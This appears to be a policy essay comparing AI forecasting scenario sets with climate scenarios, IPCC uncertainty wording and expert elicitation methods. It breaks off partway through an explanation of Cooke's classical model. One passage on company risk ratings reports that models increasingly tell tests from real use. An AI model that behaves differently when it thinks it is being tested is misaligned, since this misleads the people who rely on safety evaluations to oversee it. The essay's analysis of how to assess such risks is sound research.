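A family of climate scenarios gives many research groups the same numbers to work with and separates the drivers of emissions from policy responses. Its organisers replace it on a schedule. The AI scenario sets have some of these features.

| Set | Numbers it supplies | Who uses it | Drivers separate from responses? | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
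| Hobbs and colleagues, for the OECD | Task lengths in seven fields and nine ability scores for 2030 | International AI Safety Report | No, policy can cause a stall | No fixed cycle |
| GO-Science | Scores of 1 to 5 on six axes | UK government departments | Partly, it leaves out UK policy | Replaced after three years |
| CFG | Training compute and a research automation score, by year | Meant for policymakers | No, a treaty is one of the nine factors | No fixed cycle |
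| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Dated figures throughout the story | CFG took its compute estimates as an upper bound | Partly, the endings differ in response | Forecasts updated about every quarter |

METR's measurements come closest to being a common input. The OECD and GO-Science both cite its task lengths, and CFG scored research automation on a METR test. However, a risk modeller cannot translate a GO-Science security score of 4 into anything in the OECD's scenarios, and no shared file gives yearly values for all the scenarios.

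At present, when many teams use the same AI scenarios, they test policies against them, as departments across the UK government did with the first GO-Science set. This helps officials find weak points in a plan, but it doesn't produce comparable estimates, which climate modellers get by running dozens of models with the same emissions.

Mixing drivers with responses causes more trouble. Hobbs and colleagues' Progress Stalls scenario can result from technical limits, a fall in investment or government policy. A government could not use it as a baseline for estimating the effect of a cap on training runs, because the scenario might already include the cap. GO-Science avoids this problem for British policy, but its scenarios still include the decisions of American and Chinese governments and companies, which probably matter more.

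The sets also have contributors in common. CFG's expert panel included Kokotajlo and Lifland, and Hobbs and Docherty contributed individually. Agreement between the sets is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between groups that had worked independently.

### The slower scenarios in late 2026

GO-Science reports that the best systems could complete 12-hour software tasks by February 2026, up from about 4 minutes in March 2024. In the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, the figure for mid-2030 is only 4 hours. That figure was already out of date when the OECD published it in February 2026, because Hobbs and colleagues had stopped collecting evidence in October 2025.

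The Progress Slows scenario gives a time horizon of 48 hours for mid-2030, which is two doublings from 12 hours. At the OECD's own rate of seven months per doubling, AI would reach 48 hours in April 2027. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would move the date to October 2026. Both dates are more than three years before mid-2030.

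Directly measuring AI capabilities is becoming difficult. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and still could not find an upper limit to what the model could do. In September, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on tasks whose results are easy to check.

Other kinds of work look more like the OECD's description of slow progress, in which people still define the tasks and review important decisions. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the group's own work, and none met its standard for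 an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario, in which the systems of 2030 resemble those of 2025, is therefore already out of date. So, probably, is the software figure in Progress Slows, though not its account of what people still have to do. Progress could still stall, but from a higher level. Each new family of climate scenarios starts from recent observations, and AI scenarios need to be updated in the same way far more often.

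CFG's Plateau is easier to check because it gives dates. It describes progress flattening by late 2026 because of a lack of data and investment, but progress has not flattened. Its prediction that software teams would routinely use coding agents by mid-2026 was accurate. GO-Science's old slow scenario, AI Disappoints, has proved less accurate. In it, investors look elsewhere, but the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. GO-Science replaced it with Slow Burn, which has a higher starting point and remains possible.

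### A worked grid

A common grid for AI could cross three capability paths with three levels of safeguards and social response. Some forecasters already give estimates conditional on slow, moderate or rapid progress, which would correspond to the three capability paths. The numbers in the example below are invented, except for METR's 12 hours in February 2026.

Mid-2030 is 52 months after that. On the slow path, task length doubles every 13 months and reaches 192 hours, or about five working weeks. On the medium path, it doubles every six and a half months and reaches 3,072 hours, about a year and a half of work. On the fast path, it doubles every four months and reaches 98,304 hours, nearly fifty years of work for one person.

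Nobody can time a human on a fifty-year task, so the fast path needs a measure other than task length. Task length is an uneven measure even for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as the time a human needs increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

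Computing power is one alternative, and the speed-up that AI gives researchers is another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way to measure this speed-up. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and asked them to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, but organisers could repeat it every year with new models.

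For the other axis, suppose a risk study estimates how many ransomware attacks on a country's hospitals will succeed in 2030. Two quantities describe the safeguards. One is the share of AI-assisted attempts that developers block, which is 0% with weak safeguards, 50% with partial ones and 90% with strong ones. The other is the share of attempts that get past the hospitals' own defences, which is 5%, 3% and 1% respectively.

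Without AI, criminals would make 400 attempts a year. Unrestricted AI would multiply that by 2 on the slow path, 4 on the medium path and 10 on the fast path. The study then calculates:

successful attacks = 400 × [1 + (multiplier − 1) × (1 − share blocked)] × share that get through

For the medium path with partial safeguards this is 400 × [1 + 3 × 0.5] × 0.03, or 30 attacks.

| Successful attacks in 2030 | Weak safeguards | Partial safeguards | Strong safeguards |
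|---|---|---|---|
| Slow path | 40 | 18 | 4 |
| Medium path | 80 | 30 | 5 |
| Fast path | 200 | 66 | 8 |

The fast path leads to five times as many successful attacks as the slow one if safeguards are weak, but fewer than twice as many if they are strong. A health ministry that invests in defences therefore has less need to know how fast AI will advance.

A real study would give a range for each cell, and a second study would make the grid more useful. A second team might expect AI to make each attack more effective as well as more frequent, and estimate 120 successful attacks on the medium path with weak safeguards, where the first team estimated 80. Since both teams used the same capability path and safeguards, the difference must come from how they model attacks, and they can look for evidence about that. If each team had chosen its own scenario, nobody could tell how much of the difference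 came from their assumptions about AI capabilities and safeguards.

### When AI changes its own rate of progress

The grid treats the two axes as independent. This is reasonable for hospital defences, because faster software updates do not slow down AI research. But a cap on training runs is a safeguard that would also move the world from the fast path to a slower one, so a study that placed it in the "strong" column of the fast row would describe a future that is barely possible.

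AI capability also affects how fast AI improves. In September 2026 METR considered it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but Lifland and colleagues infer that AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times faster. With that speed-up, five years of progress at the old rate would take a little under three years. The systems at the end of those three years would speed up research further, unless something else held it back, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. A modest error in the estimate of today's speed-up can therefore grow into a large error in a forecast for 2030.

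One remedy is to follow the climate grid, which fixes the level of warming influence in each row but leaves open how the world reaches it. AI researchers could likewise fix the yearly capability values and study only the resulting harm. This would work for the hospital study, but it could not show whether a policy changes the path of capability.

That requires a model that calculates capability from its causes, including AI's own contribution. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses such a model. It forecasts only what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, which keeps government responses out of the baseline, much as the SSPs do. But this model gave the November speed-up a chance below 4%. Until such models perform better, fixed paths are the safer input for studies of harm, with calculated paths as a separate exercise.

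In a 2024 commentary in *One Earth*, Carlsen and colleagues argued that the SSPs used in climate research should take much more account of AI. According to a summary by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and could quickly make today's scenarios obsolete.

AI might have a large effect on emissions through income. If income per person grows by 1.5% a year, it roughly triples in 75 years. If AI added one percentage point to that growth, income would rise more than sixfold. Emissions would then be about twice as high as without AI, unless AI also reduced the energy needed for each dollar of income or made clean energy cheaper. It could plausibly do both, so it is uncertain whether AI would raise or lower emissions.

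## Words for likelihood and confidence

Research groups that have run the same scenario still have to tell governments how sure they are of the results. Ordinary words do this poorly, because one person calls a 55% chance "likely" while another keeps the word for 90%. In the first two IPCC reports, each team of authors described uncertainty in its own way. The IPCC has issued guidance on wording since 2000. The current version, the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), has one scale for the probability of an outcome and another for how well the evidence supports a finding.

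### The IPCC's two scales

The likelihood scale gives each term a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99% or more |
| Very likely | 90% or more |
| Likely | 66% or more |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | 33% or less |
| Very unlikely | 10% or less |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% or less |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". Authors who know enough to give a more exact range, such as 90–95%, should use the numbers instead of the word. They should also not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

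The confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", without percentages. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then grade the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence increases with both, but there is no formula, so two teams with the same grades could choose different levels. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report those two grades and do not assign a confidence level.

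Mastrandrea and colleagues also set rules for when authors may state a likelihood, which depend on how much they know.

| What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|
| The process is poorly understood or nobody can measure it | Grades for evidence and agreement only |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
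| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood, if confidence is high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, if confidence is high or very high |

The IPCC uses both scales in a finding about the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north. It calls a collapse of these currents in the twenty-first century "very unlikely", with "high confidence", for the emissions scenarios considered. "Very unlikely" means a probability of 10% or less, and "high confidence" means that the evidence is strong and experts largely agree.

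The IPCC's 2021 report on physical science no longer gave a likelihood for the collapse. It expressed only medium confidence that the currents would not collapse before 2100, and the 2010 rules require higher confidence than that to give a likelihood. The report added that a collapse, if it happened, would very likely cause abrupt shifts in regional weather. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend rating cause and effect separately in this way when one finding depends on another, because scientists may know much more about the effect than about the probability of its cause.

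IPCC authors do not always follow the rules. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) quote another IPCC sentence that combines "very unlikely" with medium confidence.

The 2010 note appears to remain in force for the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report. *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (IPCC, 2025) includes the chair's proposal for a workshop on methods of assessment, partly to see whether systematic reviews could improve the treatment of uncertainty. The chair wanted recommendations before the authors first met, since procedural changes are harder to apply later. Expert review of the first draft on physical science was due to end on 2 October 2026 (IPCC, 2026), so it is now late to introduce new rules.

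The preprint *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* argues that the rules need to be stricter because authors often base confidence statements on expert judgement that nobody could replicate. It recommends using systematic reviews to grade the evidence on how well past policies have worked.

### How readers and authors understand the terms

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the terms as the IPCC intends. They showed 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report to 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the intended probability and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence. One group saw only the sentences, a second could also open the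 IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range next to each term.

Without the table, only 6% of the ranges readers gave for the four main terms were entirely within the IPCC's. Access to the table raised this to 14%. For "very likely", the share was 3% without the table and 6% with it. This test is strict because it excludes ranges that partly overlap with the IPCC's, such as 85% to 95% for "very likely", and about six in ten ranges were of that kind. Still, more than a quarter of the ranges in each group did not overlap with the IPCC's at all. Readers' best estimates also tended towards the middle of the scale, so they thought likely events less likely, and unlikely events more likely, than the authors intended.

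A larger study, of almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages, found the same pattern around the world. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the results. Researchers randomly assigned participants to see eight IPCC sentences either with words for likelihood and the table of definitions, or with the numbers in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority read "very likely" as about 70%. Putting the numbers in the sentence doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms and brought interpretations in different languages closer together.

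Budescu also wants to change the definitions. He and other researchers calculated new boundaries for four terms from American participants' everyday understanding of them. They tested these on the Australian and British answers, and about 40% of readings were consistent with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Since most readings were inconsistent even with ranges based on ordinary usage, printing the numbers probably matters more than choosing the best boundaries. Printing them would also be easy in a report on AI.

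The people who write IPCC reports have trouble with the terms too. Kause and colleagues asked experts contributing to the Sixth Assessment Report what range of probabilities they associated with "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high and medium confidence. With high confidence, 50% of the answers for "likely" and 42% for "very unlikely" were within the official range. With medium confidence, these shares fell to 18% and 20%. Many of the 346 experts who opened the survey skipped questions, so the exact percentages may not hold for IPCC authors in general.

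In the survey, 81% of physical scientists said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with 53% of social scientists and 50% of engineers. One expert objected that the task is often to set out different perspectives, and asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" An AI panel would face the same difficulty, since its subjects include jobs, trust and political power as well as the behaviour of machines.

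Janzwood's 2020 study *Confident, likely, or both* examines how authors use the scales in finished reports. He counted the terms in three IPCC special reports from 2018 and 2019 and interviewed 14 people involved in the later two. The summaries for policymakers of the later two reports contain about 11 terms per page, up from an average of 4.3 in the 2007 assessment. Confidence terms make up 79%, 94% and 98% of the terms in the three summaries, so likelihood terms have become rare. One reason is that many of the topics, such as the social effects of land policy, do not produce the numerical results a likelihood requires.

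Janzwood also found that findings with low confidence or limited evidence are fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. Authors told him that space was short and that governments would ask why a summary included things the scientists were unsure of. Leaving such findings out of summaries of AI risk would be a serious loss, because several of the worst outcomes are among the least understood.

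### Whether confidence is a probability

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. Risk researchers, including Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn, object that this makes little sense if probability is a degree of belief. On that view, someone who is highly confident in a claim gives it a high probability. "Very high confidence that sea ice has shrunk" and "very likely that sea ice has shrunk" would then mean much the same. The IPCC's earlier guidance, for the 2007 report, came close to this view by defining high confidence as about an 8 out of 10 chance of being correct.

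Defenders of two scales reply that the scales measure different things. Suppose someone has tossed one coin 10,000 times, getting heads about half the time, and has never tossed a second coin. They might reasonably give heads a 50% probability for both. If each coin then came up heads ten times in a row, they should barely change their estimate for the first but might change it a lot for the second. A single probability does not show how much evidence is behind it, which matters to anyone deciding whether to act now or gather more evidence.

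The philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill have suggested combining the scales more clearly by attaching the confidence level to a range of probabilities. An assessor might say that the probability of a certain cyberattack is between 1% and 40% with high confidence, between 5% and 20% with medium confidence, and about 10% with low confidence. These statements are compatible, because a wider range is more likely to be right. Authors with only medium confidence in a narrow range could widen it until they had high confidence, instead of leaving out the numbers. But anyone can have very high confidence in a range of 0% to 100%, so the method is useful only if authors also report the narrower ranges.

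IPCC authors seem to let weak evidence change the probability itself. When Kause and colleagues changed "high confidence" to "medium confidence", the experts widened their ranges and also moved them towards 50%. This overlap makes it hard for readers to tell what the likelihood and confidence terms each mean. The case for two scales is sound, but the IPCC has not explained well enough how to use them together.

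### The wording of AI assessments

In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues consider it "plausible" that by 2030 AI progress will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Using the same word for all three outcomes tells readers to take each one seriously, but not which is most probable. They also write that adoption rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely remain below 10%". The 10% is a share of people, and the sentence gives no probability for "likely".

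Their wording on biological weapons is harder to interpret. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. A test can fail to rule this out because the model did well, which is evidence of danger, or because the test was too weak to settle the question, which is only a lack of evidence of safety. Either may be a good reason to add safeguards, but assessors should report which one applied.

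The United Nations panel's preliminary report lists seven areas in which the panel cannot yet draw "confident scientific conclusions", including productivity, jobs, the environment, and chemical and biological attacks by non-state groups. The report does not define a level for "confident", and the reasons for doubt differ between areas. Productivity forecasts diverge because economists make different assumptions, which the IPCC would grade as low agreement. For the environment, the problem is evidence, because companies and governments lack standard measurements. More data would help directly with the environmental questions, while the differences over productivity call for economists to compare their models.

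AI companies also use words to rate their own models. If a company rates the risk of dangerous behaviour from a new model as "low", the rating does not correspond to any term on the likelihood scale, because risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The same rating could describe a small chance of a disaster or a larger chance of a minor incident.

The company might also publish a number, for example that the model broke its security rules in 3% of test scenarios. This is a frequency in a test, and converting it into a probability of harm in ordinary use requires further assumptions. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, as Bengio and colleagues report, so a good test result is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. This is a reason to be less confident in the rating, whatever the level of risk. A rating of "low risk, medium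 confidence", with both terms defined, would give readers more information than "low" alone.

Calibrated language also creates political problems. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in the book on the IPCC edited by De Pryck and Hulme, describes how governments argued over it when they approved the 2021 summary. Saudi Arabia's delegate slowed the proceedings by repeatedly objecting to words outside the official scales, including "unequivocally" and "dominant". The AI bodies are less exposed to this tactic because no government has to approve their texts line by line.

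### A finding on biological weapons in IPCC form

The United Nations panel reports that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents. It adds that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic are poorly understood. To express this in the IPCC's terms for likelihood and confidence, authors would first have to separate three claims: that AI reduces the expertise an attacker needs, that it reduces it by a particular amount, and that this reduction makes a pandemic more likely.

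The separation matters because a single grade at the end of a long sentence is ambiguous. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) gives an example from an IPCC summary. One sentence said that the warming levels that trigger tipping points were uncertain and that the risk of crossing them increased with temperature, and it ended with "medium confidence" in brackets. Readers could not tell whether the grade applied to both parts or only to the second.

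Next, the authors would define the comparison by stating whether the models had safeguards, whether the user was a novice or a trained biologist, and whether the alternative to AI was an internet search or no help at all. They would also have to check which stages of an attack the studies covered. If most covered only planning, they would have to remove the word "deploying".

Then they would grade the evidence, and here the two AI reports differ. "Studies show" that AI lowers the threshold is a positive finding. Tests that "could not rule out" meaningful help are compatible with no effect at all. An author team would have to decide how much weight each kind of result deserved. Suppose it decided that the evidence on planning was medium and that agreement was also medium, and chose medium confidence. Since the team knows the direction of the change but not its size, the 2010 rules do not allow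 a likelihood. The finding might then read:

> Publicly available AI models reduce the expertise a novice needs to plan a biological attack, compared with an internet search (medium confidence). The size of the reduction is poorly known (limited evidence, medium agreement). Whether it makes a deliberately caused pandemic more likely is also poorly known (limited evidence, low agreement).

The grades are invented, and another team might choose different ones. But Mastrandrea and colleagues require authors to publish the reasoning behind each grade, so critics could see which judgement they disputed. The new version is also narrower than the original because it doesn't cover deploying a weapon.

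Stating a likelihood would require many more decisions. An example would be "On the medium capability path with partial safeguards, it is very unlikely (0–10%) that a non-state group will kill more than 1,000 people by 2030 in a biological attack that would have failed without AI." This sentence specifies a scenario, a death toll, a date and a test for whether AI made the difference. The IPCC's rules would also require high confidence in the probability, and the panel's description of the evidence gives no basis for that.

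### Catastrophic risks and the lowest band

The lowest term on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%. This is precise enough for most climate findings, but for catastrophes it hides important differences. If an event would kill a billion people, the expected number of deaths is 9 million at a probability of 0.9% and 1,000 at a probability of one in a million. The IPCC term is the same for both, though a government should be willing to spend far more to prevent the event if its probability is 0.9%.

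The period matters too, and an assessment that called a catastrophe "exceptionally unlikely" without giving one would be close to useless. A catastrophe with a 0.9% probability every year fits that term in any one year, but over 50 years its probability is about 36%, or "about as likely as not". The same term covers a catastrophe with a probability of one in a million per year, which has only a 0.005% probability over 50 years.

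Adding more terms, such as one for 0.1% to 1% and another for 0.01% to 0.1%, would solve only part of the problem, because readers already struggle with the low end of the scale. In the Illinois experiment, about half of the ranges readers gave for "very unlikely" lay entirely above 10%, even among those who could look up the definition. Numbers would be clearer, and the IPCC already instructs authors to prefer them when they have enough information.

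For an unprecedented AI disaster, however, assessors may not have enough information to distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand. The approach of Bradley, Helgeson and Hill would at least let them say so. For example, they could state high confidence only that the probability was between 0.01% and 10%. The nearest IPCC term, "very unlikely", does not show that this range spans a factor of a thousand.

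Leaving out such a risk because its probability is uncertain would be worse. The IPCC's 2007 report noted that it did not assess the rapid flow of ice from the polar ice sheets. *Uncertainty* points out that a levee built for the middle of the projected range of sea-level rise is very different from one built for the top. The 2010 note encourages authors to describe unlikely outcomes with large effects, in words if they have no numbers.

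The journalism researcher James Painter told Future Earth that policymakers may ignore an event if they hear only that its probability is low. They might pay more attention if scientists also stated high confidence that its effects would be severe. An AI assessment could do the same for an attack on a power grid. Engineers may know fairly well what a week without electricity would do to hospitals and water supplies, even if nobody can yet say how likely an AI system is to cause such an outage.

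## Structured elicitation of expert judgement in climate science

Climate scientists sometimes use structured expert elicitation, a formal protocol for asking experts to estimate probabilities that neither records nor models can supply. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, the engineer Granger Morgan warns against treating it as a cheap substitute for research. It helps when officials must decide before researchers can finish their work.

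Morgan also says that elicitation requires experts who can make predictions about the topic, and that people who know a great deal about a subject often can't. He is most doubtful about questions whose answers depend on how individuals and societies behave. Experts on AI risk have less to go on than glaciologists, who can use physics and measurements to judge the future of an ice sheet, and they must also judge how companies and governments will behave.

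### From choosing experts to combining answers

Organisers choose experts to cover every serious school of thought rather than to form a representative sample. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues looked for researchers who had published on ice sheets in roughly the past five years. They sought a balance of age, gender and specialism, and avoided inviting several people from the same group. Twenty-two experts took part, and nine others declined or could not come. In the organisers' experience, a panel needs at least about six experts and gains little from having more than 20.

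The next step is to define each quantity precisely enough that someone could in principle measure it. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, suggest thinking of each question as an experiment that is possible in principle but not in practice. This is hard to do. When Bamber and colleagues asked how much "discharge", the flow of ice from land into the ocean, would add to sea level, four of the 22 experts counted all of the ice, including the part below flotation, which seawater replaces and so doesn't raise sea level. One of the four carried a large weight in the final result, so the organisers had to correct that expert's figures. If glaciologists can misread a term from their own field, a question about "loss of control" of AI needs a much longer definition than surveys usually give it.

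Organisers also have to deal with overconfidence, because people usually give ranges that are too narrow. Morgan cites 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions. The truth should have fallen outside people's ranges 2% of the time, but it did much more often. Physicists make the same mistake. For over two decades, the error ranges on the recommended value for the speed of light excluded today's best measurement. Several protocols therefore begin with training in probability and uncertainty.

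The order of the questions also matters, because people who start from a best estimate tend to stay close to it. Interviewers therefore ask for the extremes first. Morgan gives the example of asking a colleague who has often driven to the airport for the longest the drive could take. The colleague says 45 minutes. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive and a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65. Morgan then asks for the shortest time, the probabilities of various times in between, and, last, the best estimate.

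Interviewers record the reasons as well as the numbers. Morgan usually brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and points out when an answer conflicts with a published result. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the result and changes the answer, but more often the expert explains why the result is unreliable. Bamber and colleagues used written questions to collect the experts' reasons. Eighteen of their 22 experts thought that outside influences, rather than natural variability, largely explained the faster loss of ice from Greenland. The panel split almost evenly on the cause in West Antarctica. Someone who sees only the final ranges would not know that the experts mostly agreed about the cause in Greenland but not in West Antarctica.

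Studies differ most in how they handle the experts' answers. In the ice-sheet study, the experts discussed the questions together, answered them privately over six to eight hours, and saw provisional results the next day, but few changed their answers. A draft report for the US Climate Change Science Program, CCSP (2008), lists as an advantage of elicitation that it avoids the social pressure that may constrain extreme views in a group discussion.

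Morgan generally prefers to show each expert's answer separately, because a combined distribution may represent nobody's view if the experts have different models in mind. Organisers who combine answers should average the probabilities, not the percentiles. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range but which both consider very unlikely to contain the true value.

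### What climate scientists learned from their experts

In 1995 Morgan and David Keith published interviews in which they asked 16 American climate scientists for, among other things, a probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide. Fifteen gave broadly similar answers of a few degrees. The sixteenth was nearly certain that the warming would be well below 1°C. Averaging the distributions with equal weights would give such low warming a probability of about 6%, almost all of it from that one scientist. Plotting the 16 distributions side by side shows both the broad agreement and the exception.

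In a later study, *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) let experts say how unsure they were of their own probabilities. They asked about five tipping points, where a small amount of extra warming could set off a disproportionate change. They defined each change, for example as a "largely ice-free" state for the Greenland ice sheet and as the loss of at least half the rainforest to drier vegetation for the Amazon. The experts judged whether warming would make such a change inevitable, since the change itself could take centuries.

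Fifty-two scientists filled in a computer questionnaire, and 43 of them gave a lower and an upper probability for each event under three warming paths running to 2200. An expert who thought a collapse possible but had little evidence could answer "0 to 60%". Most elicitations require a single distribution. Millner, Calel and colleagues ask in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty* whether that is enough to express what climate scientists know.

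Kriegler and colleagues used the answers of the experts who knew each system best to calculate the lowest probability of triggering at least one of the five changes.

| Warming above the level in 2000 | Lowest probability, experts weighted equally | Lowest probability, weights allowed to vary widely | Cases in which an expert's lower probability was zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 10% | 0% | 71% |
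| 2–4°C | 36% | 16% | 33% |
| Above 4°C | 69% | 56% | 10% |

The individual ranges were very wide, and a third of them covered at least half of the scale from 0% to 100%. The upper bounds on the probability of triggering at least one change were mostly close to 100%, so they are almost uninformative. The lower bounds are more useful because they show that the experts, despite great uncertainty, did not regard these changes as remote possibilities. Participation was voluntary, however, so scientists who worried about tipping points may have been more likely to take part. The experts gave their answers conditional on warming, so they did not have to predict emissions.

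The ice-sheet studies also asked experts to assume a given amount of warming. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published the first in 2013. For a world 3.5°C warmer than before industrialisation, the experts' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level between 2010 and 2100 was 29 cm, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm. Bamber and colleagues held two workshops in 2018 and specified a temperature path for each set of questions, so that experts' opinions about climate sensitivity would not affect their answers about ice. The median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 was 26 cm with 2°C of warming (3 to 81 cm) and 51 cm with 5°C (7 to 178 cm). After adding the expansion of warmer seawater and other sources, Bamber and colleagues estimated a median total rise of 111 cm with 5°C of warming and found that it could exceed 2 metres.

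The experts became less certain in the six years between the two studies. Bamber and colleagues think this is probably because researchers had learned more about processes that could speed up ice loss, such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs. AI researchers can expect the same at times, and a range that widens from one round to the next does not mean the elicitation has failed.

At the 2018 workshops, experts also judged how likely bad outcomes are to occur together. For example, they estimated how likely surface melting was to exceed their 95th percentile for it if the flow of ice from Greenland into the sea exceeded theirs for that. The probability would be 5% if the two were unrelated, but a very hot century could cause both. Including these links raised the estimates by roughly 15%. Links between risks matter for AI as well, because a developer that neglects one safeguard may well neglect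 others.

The IPCC was slower to adopt structured elicitation for its best-known risk diagrams, the "burning embers". Each ember is a column that changes colour from white through yellow to red, and in later versions purple, as warming increases the risk. *Burning Embers*, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, many of whom had worked on IPCC assessments, reports that the scientists who made the first diagram in 2001 agreed on the colour changes through discussion, but did not use a systematic method or document how they decided.

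This made later changes hard to interpret. In 2001, assessors judged that the risk from large-scale events such as the collapse of an ice sheet would become high at about 5.5°C of warming. By 2018 the assessed threshold was below 2°C. Zommers and colleagues attribute most such changes to new research, which is plausible, but the authors also changed, and only two of the 19 who wrote the relevant chapter in 2007 had worked on the one in 2001. Without a record of individual judgements, nobody can tell how much of a shift came from new evidence and how much from the change of authors.

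For the IPCC's 2019 report on land, eight authors followed a written protocol to draw the burning embers diagrams, which use colour to show levels of risk. They extracted evidence from over 300 articles into a shared database and agreed on what each level of risk meant in numbers of people or hectares. Each author then privately estimated where the colours should change, saw everyone's anonymous estimates, and could revise their own. A facilitator led the final discussion until the group agreed. The IPCC's 2019 report on oceans used a scoring system without a formal elicitation. Zommers and colleagues recommend an explicit, transparent and systematic process for all future embers. The AI panels could adopt such a process with little extra work, since their members already meet to agree on a text.

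### Cooke's classical model

None of these steps shows which experts to believe. Kriegler and colleagues considered scoring experts on past performance but found it impractical. The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, scores experts during the elicitation itself. Hanea and Nane describe it in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* as the best-known method for weighting experts by performance, and as fairly demanding.

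Besides the questions the study is meant to answer, the experts answer test questions from their own field, usually ten or more. The organisers know the answers to these or will soon learn them. For each question, the experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, and the true answer should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

The calibration score measures how far an expert departs from these shares. Write *p* for the expected shares and *s* for the shares observed over *m* questions. TU Delft's *2.3.4 Computing calibration scores* gives the formula:

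I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

calibration = 1 − F(2 × m × I(s, p))

F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The result is a p-value, roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Suppose three experts answer ten test questions. For expert A, the truth falls below the 5th percentile once, in the second interval four times, in the third five times, and never above the 95th percentile. Then I = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.075, where the empty interval counts as zero. Multiplying by 20 gives 1.5. A's calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 1.5, which is 0.68.

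The information score rewards narrow ranges. Say one test question asks how many metres a glacier retreated last year. Expert A answers 30, 45 and 65 for the three percentiles, B answers 98, 104 and 110, and C answers 10, 40 and 80. The true figure is 50. The smallest interval containing all of these numbers runs from 10 to 110, and the method adds 10% at each end, which makes it 0 to 120. A's four intervals take up 25%, 12.5%, 16.7% and 45.8% of that range. The score compares the probability A gives each interval with its share of the range:

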